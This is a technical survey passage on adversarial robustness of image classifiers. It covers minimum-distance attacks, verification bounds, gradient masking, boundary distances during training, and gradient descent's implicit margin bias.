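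If PGD succeeds with a budget of ε, the distance is at most ε. One run doesn't show how much smaller it is, so evaluating five budgets takes five runs, whereas a minimum-distance attack gives results for every budget at once. PGD also depends on a step size that may need tuning for each network.

AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboard of robust networks, combines four attacks at one budget. Two use different losses with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The third is FAB, and the fourth, Square, searches at random and needs no gradients. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at that budget but no distance for individual images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes rankings depend on the budget. Changing the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks at least five places.

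One can still turn a fixed-budget attack into a distance measurement by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

### Lower bounds and exact distances

Bound propagation proves robustness by starting with the range of each input value, such as x₁ − r to x₁ + r, and computing a range for each unit's possible outputs, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit margin is positive, no perturbation of ℓ∞ size r or less can change the prediction. Repeating the calculation with different values of r gives the largest radius the method can prove.

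These ranges are often too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how units depend on each other. For example, two units may each have a high maximum but never reach it for the same input. Tighter versions bound each unit with linear functions of the input, which preserve some of this dependence. But the errors still accumulate with depth, and for a large network with standard training, the provable radius can be far smaller than the true distance.

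Mixed-integer programming gives exact distances for ReLU networks. The program assigns each unit a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the original class tie with a rival. Bound propagation also helps, because a unit whose range doesn't include zero is always on or always off and needs no variable. With k uncertain units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, although the solver can rule out many of them at once.

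Verification programs can handle larger networks when they check robustness at a fixed budget than when they compute exact distances. MIPVerify, the solver-based program of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, checked robustness at fixed budgets for networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units, though these networks had been trained in a way that made them unusually easy to verify. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting into cases, can do the same for some convolutional networks with millions of parameters. Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify to compute exact distances for networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and even at this size it failed to find a proven optimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images on average.

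The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the boundary but does not guarantee one. It applies the Lipschitz inequality, which divides the logit margin by the steepest slope nearby, but estimates that slope from samples. The method computes gradients at many random points around the input, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution serves as the Lipschitz constant. Because this constant is estimated from samples, it can be too small, and the score can then exceed the true distance. Goodfellow pointed out in the same year that if rounding makes a network's output flat almost everywhere, the sampled gradients are zero and the score is infinite, even though adversarial examples exist.

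### How close do attacks come to the true distance?

Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances, which can be used to check the estimates that attacks give. They trained three architectures in three ways on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked about 2,250 test images per dataset in the ℓ∞ norm. For each image, they kept the shortest successful perturbation found by any of seven methods, including DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD and random noise.

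| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the distance | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images with an error below 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| R² of a linear fit between attack distance and exact distance | 0.992 | 0.997 |

An R² of 1 would mean that a linear formula could convert the attack's distance into the exact distance. The errors were therefore predictable as well as small, and a simple correction could remove much of them. A set of attack parameters that required less computation did about as well, with average overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%.

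It's unclear how far this extends to larger networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 48–56% accurate with standard training. The comparison also leaves out images for which the solver found no proven optimum, and these may also be harder for attacks. The networks included adversarially trained ones but no defences that mislead attacks through their gradients. The study does show that, on small networks, a varied pool of attacks can come very close to the true distance.

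For larger networks, the best available reference is the shortest perturbation that any attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used this to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality score is based on the curve of robust accuracy against the budget. The area under this curve is the average distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Write A for an attack's average, A* for the average of the shortest perturbations found by all the attacks together, ρ for clean accuracy, and ε₀ for the largest of those shortest distances. Then

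optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀.

On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD shared the top ℓ2 score, 92.9%, and a version of APGD that aims at specific classes had the top ℓ∞ score, 97.6%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so Cinà and colleagues combined it with a search over budgets. Two DeepFool implementations scored low, and the better one reached 40.6% for ℓ2. Scores also varied between implementations of the same attack. For the ℓ1 norm, one library's version of APGD scored about 26% and the original scored 90.9%, because the library's version restarted five times at each budget and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets.

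An attack can score high and still have a large relative error. Suppose that clean accuracy is 100%, the largest distance is 1 and the best average is 0.1. An attack whose average is 0.2 overestimates the distance by a factor of two, yet scores 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Even an attack that scores 100% may overestimate the distances, because every attack in the comparison may have missed the same adversarial examples.

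No single attack was best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into ensembles. They recorded how quickly seven minimum-distance attacks improved on 17 robust networks. They then built the ensembles greedily, repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack, restart or target class improved the combined result most per extra pass. When tested on 13 other networks with 12,000 passes per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

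This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the reference distances came from the same pool of attacks and AutoAttack's curve was interpolated between ten budgets. Comparing robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets avoids both problems. At those budgets, the ensembles lowered measured ℓ2 robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet network they lowered it from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't reliably evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients, because all their attacks rely on gradients.

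### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation showed how a change in logit scale can look like robustness. The method first trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. It then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs without the division. In early tests, distillation reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

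Carlini and Wagner found that the second network had learned to produce much larger logits to compensate for the division. The average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At that scale, the leading class's softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic and the gradient of the loss rounds to 0, so an attack that follows this gradient never leaves the starting point. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by using logit differences, and it succeeded on every image.

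| Average ℓ2 distance to the nearest wrong class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| Distilled network | 1.7 | 0.36 |

The logits had grown about 80-fold, while the distance to the boundary rose by a quarter on MNIST and roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, where it was still very small. Dividing the logits by T again restored the effectiveness of the search used by Szegedy and colleagues but not that of the fast gradient sign method, a difference that remained unexplained.

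Croce and Hein showed the same problem in a later defence for CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255, a 110-layer network appeared to have 90.2% robust accuracy. They divided its logits by a million, which doesn't move the boundary, and the figure fell to 12.9%. A larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. Under FAB, whose first-order estimates don't depend on logit scale, the original network had 0.3% robust accuracy.

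Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, adds a penalty during training when a network gives an image and its adversarial version different logits. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for many more steps against a network trained this way and measured 0.6% accuracy. The loss around the images was bumpy, so a short attack could get stuck even though the gradients hadn't vanished.

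Running an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation catches some of these failures. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it doesn't, Cinà and colleagues note, something is wrong with the attack or the way it was run.

### A distance bracketed from both sides

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to apply all these methods by hand. Suppose that it has two classes and that a perturbation changes its two input values by a and b. The units output

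h₁ = ReLU(1 + a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b − 0.5),

and the logit margin is m = 3 − h₁ − 2h₂. At the original input, a and b are zero, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 2. The aim is to find the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary.

DeepFool gives an upper bound on the distance. At the start, the second unit is off and the margin's gradient is (−1, −1), with an ℓ1 norm of 2. Dividing the margin of 2 by this norm gives an estimated distance of 1, and the perturbation (1, 1) does bring the margin to zero. Restarting from (0.5, −0.5), where both units are on, gives a smaller bound. The margin there is 1 and the gradient is (−3, 1), so moving each coordinate by 1/4 leads to (0.75, −0.75), where the margin is also zero. This lowers the upper bound to 0.75.

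Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the distance. If neither input changes by more than r, then h₁ is at most 1 + 2r and, for r ≥ 0.25, h₂ is at most 2r − 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 3 − (1 + 2r) − 2(2r − 0.5) = 3 − 6r, which is positive for r below 0.5, so the distance is at least 0.5. This bound is loose because h₁ is largest when b = r and h₂ is largest when b = −r, so they cannot both reach their maximum at the same input. Bounding each unit by a linear function of a and b partly accounts for this. For r between 0.5 and 1, the margin is then at least 2.5 − 4r, which raises the lower bound on the distance to 0.625.

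A CLEVER-style estimate could be too high here. The steepest slope is 4, which gives a valid lower bound of 2/4 = 0.5. But if the second unit were off at every sampled point, the largest sampled slope would be 2 and the estimate would be 2/2 = 1, which is more than the upper bound.

The attacks and the proofs place the distance between 0.625 and 0.75. Splitting the problem into cases, as a mixed-integer solver does, closes the gap:

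| Units that are on | Shortest perturbation that brings the margin to zero | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 |
| Second only | (0.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |
| Neither | None, since the margin is always 3 | – |

The smallest of these sizes is the exact distance, 0.75.

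## How close to the boundary do real inputs lie, and does the distance go with test accuracy?

Standard training first moves the decision boundary away from the images and then brings it closer again while accuracy keeps rising. By the end, most images lie very close to it.

### Distance over the course of training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate distances to the boundary after every epoch, or pass through the training data, on random samples of 1,000 images from the training and test sets. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the images lay very close to the boundary before training. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then fell for the rest of the 40 epochs, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was still falling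 when accuracy had almost stopped changing. The distance fell less for a fully connected network on MNIST. The paper reports the same pattern for CIFAR-10 but has graphs only for the other two datasets.

Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the shrinking distances, because test error was falling at the same time and the distances were about the same for training and test images. The networks were also large enough to keep the boundary farther away, since the same architectures kept much larger distances when PGD examples replaced half of each training batch. With that change, the average distance fell only slightly during training on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST it rose to nearly twice the ℓ2 distance of standard training.

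Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, which may partly explain the decline in average distance. The loss penalizes mistakes, so training pulls the boundary toward misclassified images. Once the boundary has passed such an image, the image counts as correct but is still very close to the boundary, so it lowers the average for correctly classified images. However, that average fell by more than these images could explain.

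DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance, and its error may change as the network becomes more curved. A second method that underestimates the distance is therefore a useful check.

### The smallest distance and the average distance

Wu and Yu estimated the distances with the Lipschitz lower bound, using slopes sampled around each image. They counted the distances of misclassified images as negative. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance fell during training, as it had with DeepFool, but the minimum rose.

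Wu and Yu saw the same thing in a linear classifier, where the distance formula is exact. They trained it to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, which a flat boundary can separate without error. The minimum distance rose toward that of an SVM, as theory predicts for separable data. The average distance dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling, so the decline doesn't require a curved boundary.

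Maximizing the minimum distance to the boundary can reduce the average distance. Suppose that one class has nine points at (3, 0) and one at (0.2, 1), and that the other class has their mirror images at (−3, 0) and (−0.2, −1). The boundary with w = (1, 0) is 3 units from the easy points and 0.2 from the hard ones, for an average of 2.72. Tilting the boundary to w = (1, 2.8) moves it away from the two hard points but closer to the eighteen easy ones, so that it is about 1.01 units from every point. Both boundaries classify everything correctly, but the second, which an SVM would choose, has five times the minimum distance and little more than a third of the average.

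The average distance can increase with little change in accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Wu and Yu estimated an average distance of 0.09 with standard training and 0.31 with a regularizer that rewards large distances in the last hidden layer while limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. Clean accuracy was 78.8% with standard training and 78.1% with the regularizer. Part of the increase in distance could come from the estimation method, which underestimates the distance less for smoother networks. But Carlini and Wagner's attack had given an average of 0.17 for a standard network with the same architecture. That figure is an upper bound and is still well below 0.31, so most of the increase is probably real.

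The robust accuracies in the same study are harder to trust. On MNIST, the standard convolutional network kept 87.5% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which would imply an average distance of at least 1.7. Wu and Yu's own estimate of the distance was 1.01, and Carlini and Wagner's attack had found 1.36 for this architecture. High confidence may have masked the gradients in this network, as it did in distilled networks.

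### Confidence in standard and adversarially trained networks

Standard training keeps raising the network's confidence while the average distance to the boundary falls. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a network that already classifies the training images correctly can still reduce the loss by making its logit margins larger.

Networks trained to be robust are usually less confident than standard ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident on average, even on unchanged images. Under a PGD attack, the standard networks were more confident in their wrong answers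 than in their right ones.

The robust networks can have smaller logit margins and larger distances because their scores change more slowly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched around CIFAR-10 test images for the largest change in a network's outputs per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input. The average was 426 for a standard network and 26 for an adversarially trained one. If the slope fell by the same factor of about 16 and the logit margin fell from 10 to 3, the first-order estimate of the distance would still rise almost fivefold.

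Grabinski and colleagues also report calibration errors, which measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the mean error was 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The standard networks are nearly always certain and mostly right, so 0.67 is too large to be their average mismatch. The direction of the difference is therefore more informative than its size.

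Low confidence doesn't reliably indicate a distant boundary. Two of the architectures had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One normalizes its features and final weights, and the other combines several networks.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some adversarially trained text classifiers were far more confident than a standard model. They seemed more robust because their extreme confidence disrupted the search for adversarial examples. Just rescaling a standard model's logits had a similar effect without changing any prediction.

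### How the distance depends on direction

A single distance per image doesn't show in which directions the boundary is close. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions and measured the distance to the boundary within each set.

They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. Its median distances were:

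| Directions allowed | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three random noise directions | 102 |

The network had placed its boundary across the useful direction and mostly ignored the others.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how far images lie from the boundary in directions given by wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

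To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small distances moved to the high frequencies, although not as an exact mirror image. This suggests that the data were largely responsible. When the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the boundary moved far away in those directions, but accuracy on the original test images fell by only about three percentage points.

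This last result seems to conflict with the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, in which directions missing from the data keep the steep slopes they had at the start of training. But that theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so training may still change how it responds to patterns missing from the data. That could explain the difference, but neither study tests this explanation.

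Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most in high-frequency directions, even though on CIFAR-10 the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency. Small changes to training images can therefore move the boundary far in directions perpendicular to those changes.

### Does the distance predict test accuracy?

During standard training, distance and accuracy move in opposite directions after the first epoch. Adversarial training also tends to increase distance and lower accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. But neither comparison shows whether, among fully trained standard networks, those with larger distances are more accurate on new images.

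In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024) tested whether distance to the boundary goes with test accuracy, using 550 networks from a 2020 competition. The networks form eight groups, called tasks, and those in the same task were trained on the same dataset with different settings. All had large enough logit margins on the training images to bring the training loss nearly to zero, but their test accuracies differed. For each network, they averaged the distance to the boundary over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

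They suspected that the shortest path to the boundary often runs in directions that don't matter for new images. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. An attacker can change them, but a network's response to such changes has little to do with how well it reads digits. They therefore also measured the distance in only a few directions, those in which the training images vary most. These are the leading principal components of the data. With ℓ2 distances, the first-order estimate for classes i and j becomes

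d(x) = (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇zᵢ(x) − ∇zⱼ(x))‖₂,

where P keeps only the part of the gradient along the chosen components. If the logit gap is 10 and its gradient has length 5, the ordinary estimate is 2. If the part of the gradient along the chosen components has length 0.5, the restricted estimate is 20.

The number of components ranged from three to eight, depending on where the variance levelled off. Like DeepFool, the method repeats the estimate, moving a quarter of the computed step each time and keeping every value within the range found in the data. The ordinary distances came from one first-order estimate, because a single estimate predicted accuracy better than repeated steps did.

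The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between average distance and test accuracy. It is 1 if ranking the networks by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and −1 if it gives the opposite order.

| Dataset | Restricted distance | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.66 | 0.63 |
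| CINIC-10, without batch normalization | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.66 means that the measure orders 83% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 62% for a correlation of 0.24. Distances at the first hidden layer averaged 0.51.

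The correlation depended on the choice of directions. On two tasks, Mouton and colleagues tried successive sets of ten components in order of decreasing variance, and the correlation gradually fell until it was negative. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), shows that adding more components generally lowers the correlation to that of ordinary distances. The exception was CINIC-10 without batch normalization, where more components improved the correlation.

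Restricted distance predicts accuracy less reliably when shallow networks are compared with deep ones, because its relationship to accuracy can differ between them. High-variance directions seem to be the useful ones for these photographs, but they don't have to be for other data. Because the study only compares trained networks, it can't show that increasing the restricted distance during training would improve accuracy.

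This can be consistent with the finding that boundaries are closest in useful directions, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared small sets of directions with each other. An unrestricted search can combine slight slopes across thousands of directions, so it may find a much shorter path to the boundary than any path within one small set.

### How far apart are the classes?

If two nearly identical images had different labels, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Yang and colleagues looked for such pairs by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each dataset, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

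| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget | Half the gap between training images, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 18 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, half of the smallest gap is 0.106, or about 27/255. A boundary midway between the classes could therefore lie more than three times the usual budget of 8/255 from every training image.

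Yang and colleagues proved that such a boundary exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays the same.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, the method becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which may put a new photograph in the wrong class. Separation therefore shows that a classifier could fit the labels we have and keep large distances to the boundary, but not that a network can learn to do so from the available data.

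### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

Some theorists have argued that small distances to the boundary are unavoidable in high dimensions, whatever the classifier. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. If a class's images were spread evenly through the region a classifier assigns to that class, almost all of them would be close to the boundary. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that isn't too small.

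Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result of this kind for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. These images form a cube with sides of length 1. Take a class whose region fills at most half the cube, and let U be the highest value of that class's probability density. A random image of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of the boundary with probability at least

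1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the exponent, and the formula here includes that correction.

If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1. For ε = 2, which is about 9/255 per value in an image the size of CIFAR-10's, the theorem then covers all but about 3 images in 10 million. But images spread this evenly would look like random noise. If the class instead fills a slightly smaller cube with sides of length 0.995, the large number of dimensions raises U to 0.995⁻³⁰⁷², or about 4.9 million. The guaranteed probability then drops below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

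Real images are confined much more tightly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the principal components, containing all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds with n values each, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 × 96. At the smaller size, the theorem guarantees a boundary only within changes of about half the pixel range per value, whereas actual attacks typically needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01. The volumes are rough, since most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. But for the theorem to guarantee a boundary within changes of 0.01, the true exponent would have to be less than 1/2,000 of the estimated 0.80.

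*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives another version of the argument, in which any classifier with a fixed error rate has mistakes close to most inputs if the data are spread out enough for measure to concentrate. This result also depends on how the data are distributed, and Zhao concludes that the geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

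Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This isn't sufficient, because two classes could share the same small region. A robust classifier does exist if the regions are also far enough apart. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that this separation holds in common image datasets, although samples can't prove it for all possible images.

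### Does higher resolution bring the boundary closer?

More input values don't by themselves make a task less robust. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. They proved that this multiplies both the image's ℓ2 length and the best achievable ℓ2 distance by b. Yet standard networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. With adversarial training, the distances grew roughly in line with the theorem.

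Copied pixels add no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images to several sizes. At each size, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool the most robust of 16 networks on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images that the networks had to trace to their generators.

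These figures are averages per value, and the larger images have 39 times as many values. The total ℓ2 distance grew by a factor of about 2.6 for the food images and 1.3 for the AI-generated ones. The images' ℓ2 length grew about 6.25-fold, so the distance shrank relative to that length. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network architectures cause this.

### Why networks don't reach the available distance

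Networks can keep the boundary away from their training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network resisted a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. The attack is fairly weak, so both figures may be too high, but the large difference suggests that keeping the boundary away from new images is harder. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and emphasizes the amount of training data.

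Poor generalization can't be the only reason the boundary lies close to real inputs, because standard training also leaves it close to the training images. A second artificial dataset from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows that a network can learn a nearby boundary even when a more distant one would also separate the classes. Along one direction, the two classes alternated every 10 units, so boundaries midway between them would be 5 units from the points. Along another direction, a single flat boundary could separate the classes, but it would be at most ε from the points. The network used the alternating pattern when ε was below 0.2 but switched to the flat boundary when ε was above 0.5, even though this reduced the distance from about 5 to at most 1. Both solutions classified every test point correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let straight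 lines connect points of the same class, even when a more complicated boundary would be farther away.

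## Does gradient descent's preference for large margins move the boundary away from the data?

A network large enough to fit its training data can usually do so with many different sets of weights, some of which put the decision boundary much farther from the data than others. The training method influences which set the network ends up with, even when distance doesn't appear in the loss. Theorists call this influence the method's implicit bias. In a linear classifier, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss turns the weights toward those of an SVM, which maximize the smallest distance from the training data to the boundary. A similar theorem holds for many deep networks, but it concerns a margin measured relative to the size of the weights, which in a network is not the same as distance.

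### The convergence theorem

Most of this theory deals with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with a single output f(x) whose sign gives the prediction. The logit margin is then y·f(x).

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters (weights and biases) by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers is homogeneous if it has no biases after the first layer. The normalized margin here is the smallest logit margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ is the vector of all the parameters and ‖θ‖ is its ℓ2 norm.

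Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss can be the logistic loss or the exponential loss, which is the sum of e^(−y·f(x)) over the training examples. Suppose that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is correctly classified. For the exponential loss, this means below 1. Then the loss tends to zero, ‖θ‖ tends to infinity, and the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

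minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights approach must be of this kind. Ji and Telgarsky then proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the weights do converge to a single direction.

This problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. In a direction with normalized margin γ, the weights must have length γ^(−1/L) to bring every logit margin up to at least 1, so the shortest solution lies in the direction with the largest γ. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a solution, which here require θ to be a sum of the gradients of the logit margins with respect to the weights, each multiplied by a coefficient λᵢ ≥ 0. This coefficient is zero unless example i has a margin of exactly 1, so only the examples with the smallest margin contribute to the sum, as in an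 SVM.

The proof follows a smoothed version of the normalized margin, which is ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖ᴸ for the exponential loss. With N training examples, the two differ by at most ln N/‖θ‖ᴸ, which approaches zero as the weights grow. Each update has one part that lengthens θ and another that turns it. Lyu and Li showed that once the loss is low enough, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever θ turns. Since it can't rise without limit, θ must at times grow while barely turning, and the weights then nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

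Every KKT point is optimal for a linear classifier, but for a network it need not have the largest normalized margin. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, examined two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. If a flat boundary separates the data and every example has a mirror image with the opposite label, gradient flow from small initial weights reaches the largest margin, and the network becomes a linear classifier with the same boundary as an SVM. However, adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest possible.

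### Why a larger margin can come with a smaller distance

In an SVM, smaller weights mean a larger distance, because the length of the weight vector is the slope of the score. In a network, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights across all layers, so it doesn't determine the slope.

The normalized margin still gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. For a two-layer network f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), the slope is at most Σ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖₂, which is at most ½‖θ‖², so a normalized margin of γ guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 2γ. Training that increases γ therefore raises this bound, but the actual distance can fall at the same time.

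An example from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, shows how. Suppose that there are 10,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions. Input xᵢ has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, and half the inputs belong to each class. Three networks give every input a logit margin of exactly 1:

- One unit per example, with constants: f(x) is the sum of yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x/5,000 − 1).
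- One unit per example, without constants: f(x) is the sum of yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x/10,000).
- One unit per class: each unit adds up xᵢ·x/10,000 over its own class before applying ReLU, and f(x) is the positive unit's output minus the negative unit's.

The table uses the scaling of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights that makes ‖θ‖ smallest without changing the function.

| Network | ‖θ‖² | Guaranteed distance, 2/‖θ‖² | Actual ℓ2 distance |
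|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with constants | 20,004 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| One unit per example, without constants | 200 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| One unit per class | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1 |

From top to bottom, the normalized margin rises about 7,000-fold and the distance falls from 50 to 1. In the first network, the constants keep all but one unit switched off until the input has moved by 50, so only that unit can affect the output before then. Those constants account for nearly half of ‖θ‖², so a preference for small weights disfavors them. In the second network, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds, and a tiny change in 5,000 coordinates switches on all the opposing units together. In the third, every coordinate affects the output.

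### One perturbation for every example

Vardi and colleagues proved that this conflict isn't limited to hand-picked networks. They considered inputs of length √d in d dimensions and first showed that a robust network exists. If the inner product of any two inputs is at most cd in absolute value, for some c below 1, the network can have one unit per example, with

vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 2xⱼ/(d(1 − c)) and bⱼ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c).

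Before ReLU, unit j has the value 1 at its own example and at most −1 at every other. The length of wⱼ is 2/(√d(1 − c)), so a perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes each value by at most ½. The example's own unit stays on, all the others stay off, and the prediction doesn't change. For nearly orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions, c is close to zero, so no perturbation up to a length of about 25 changes the prediction.

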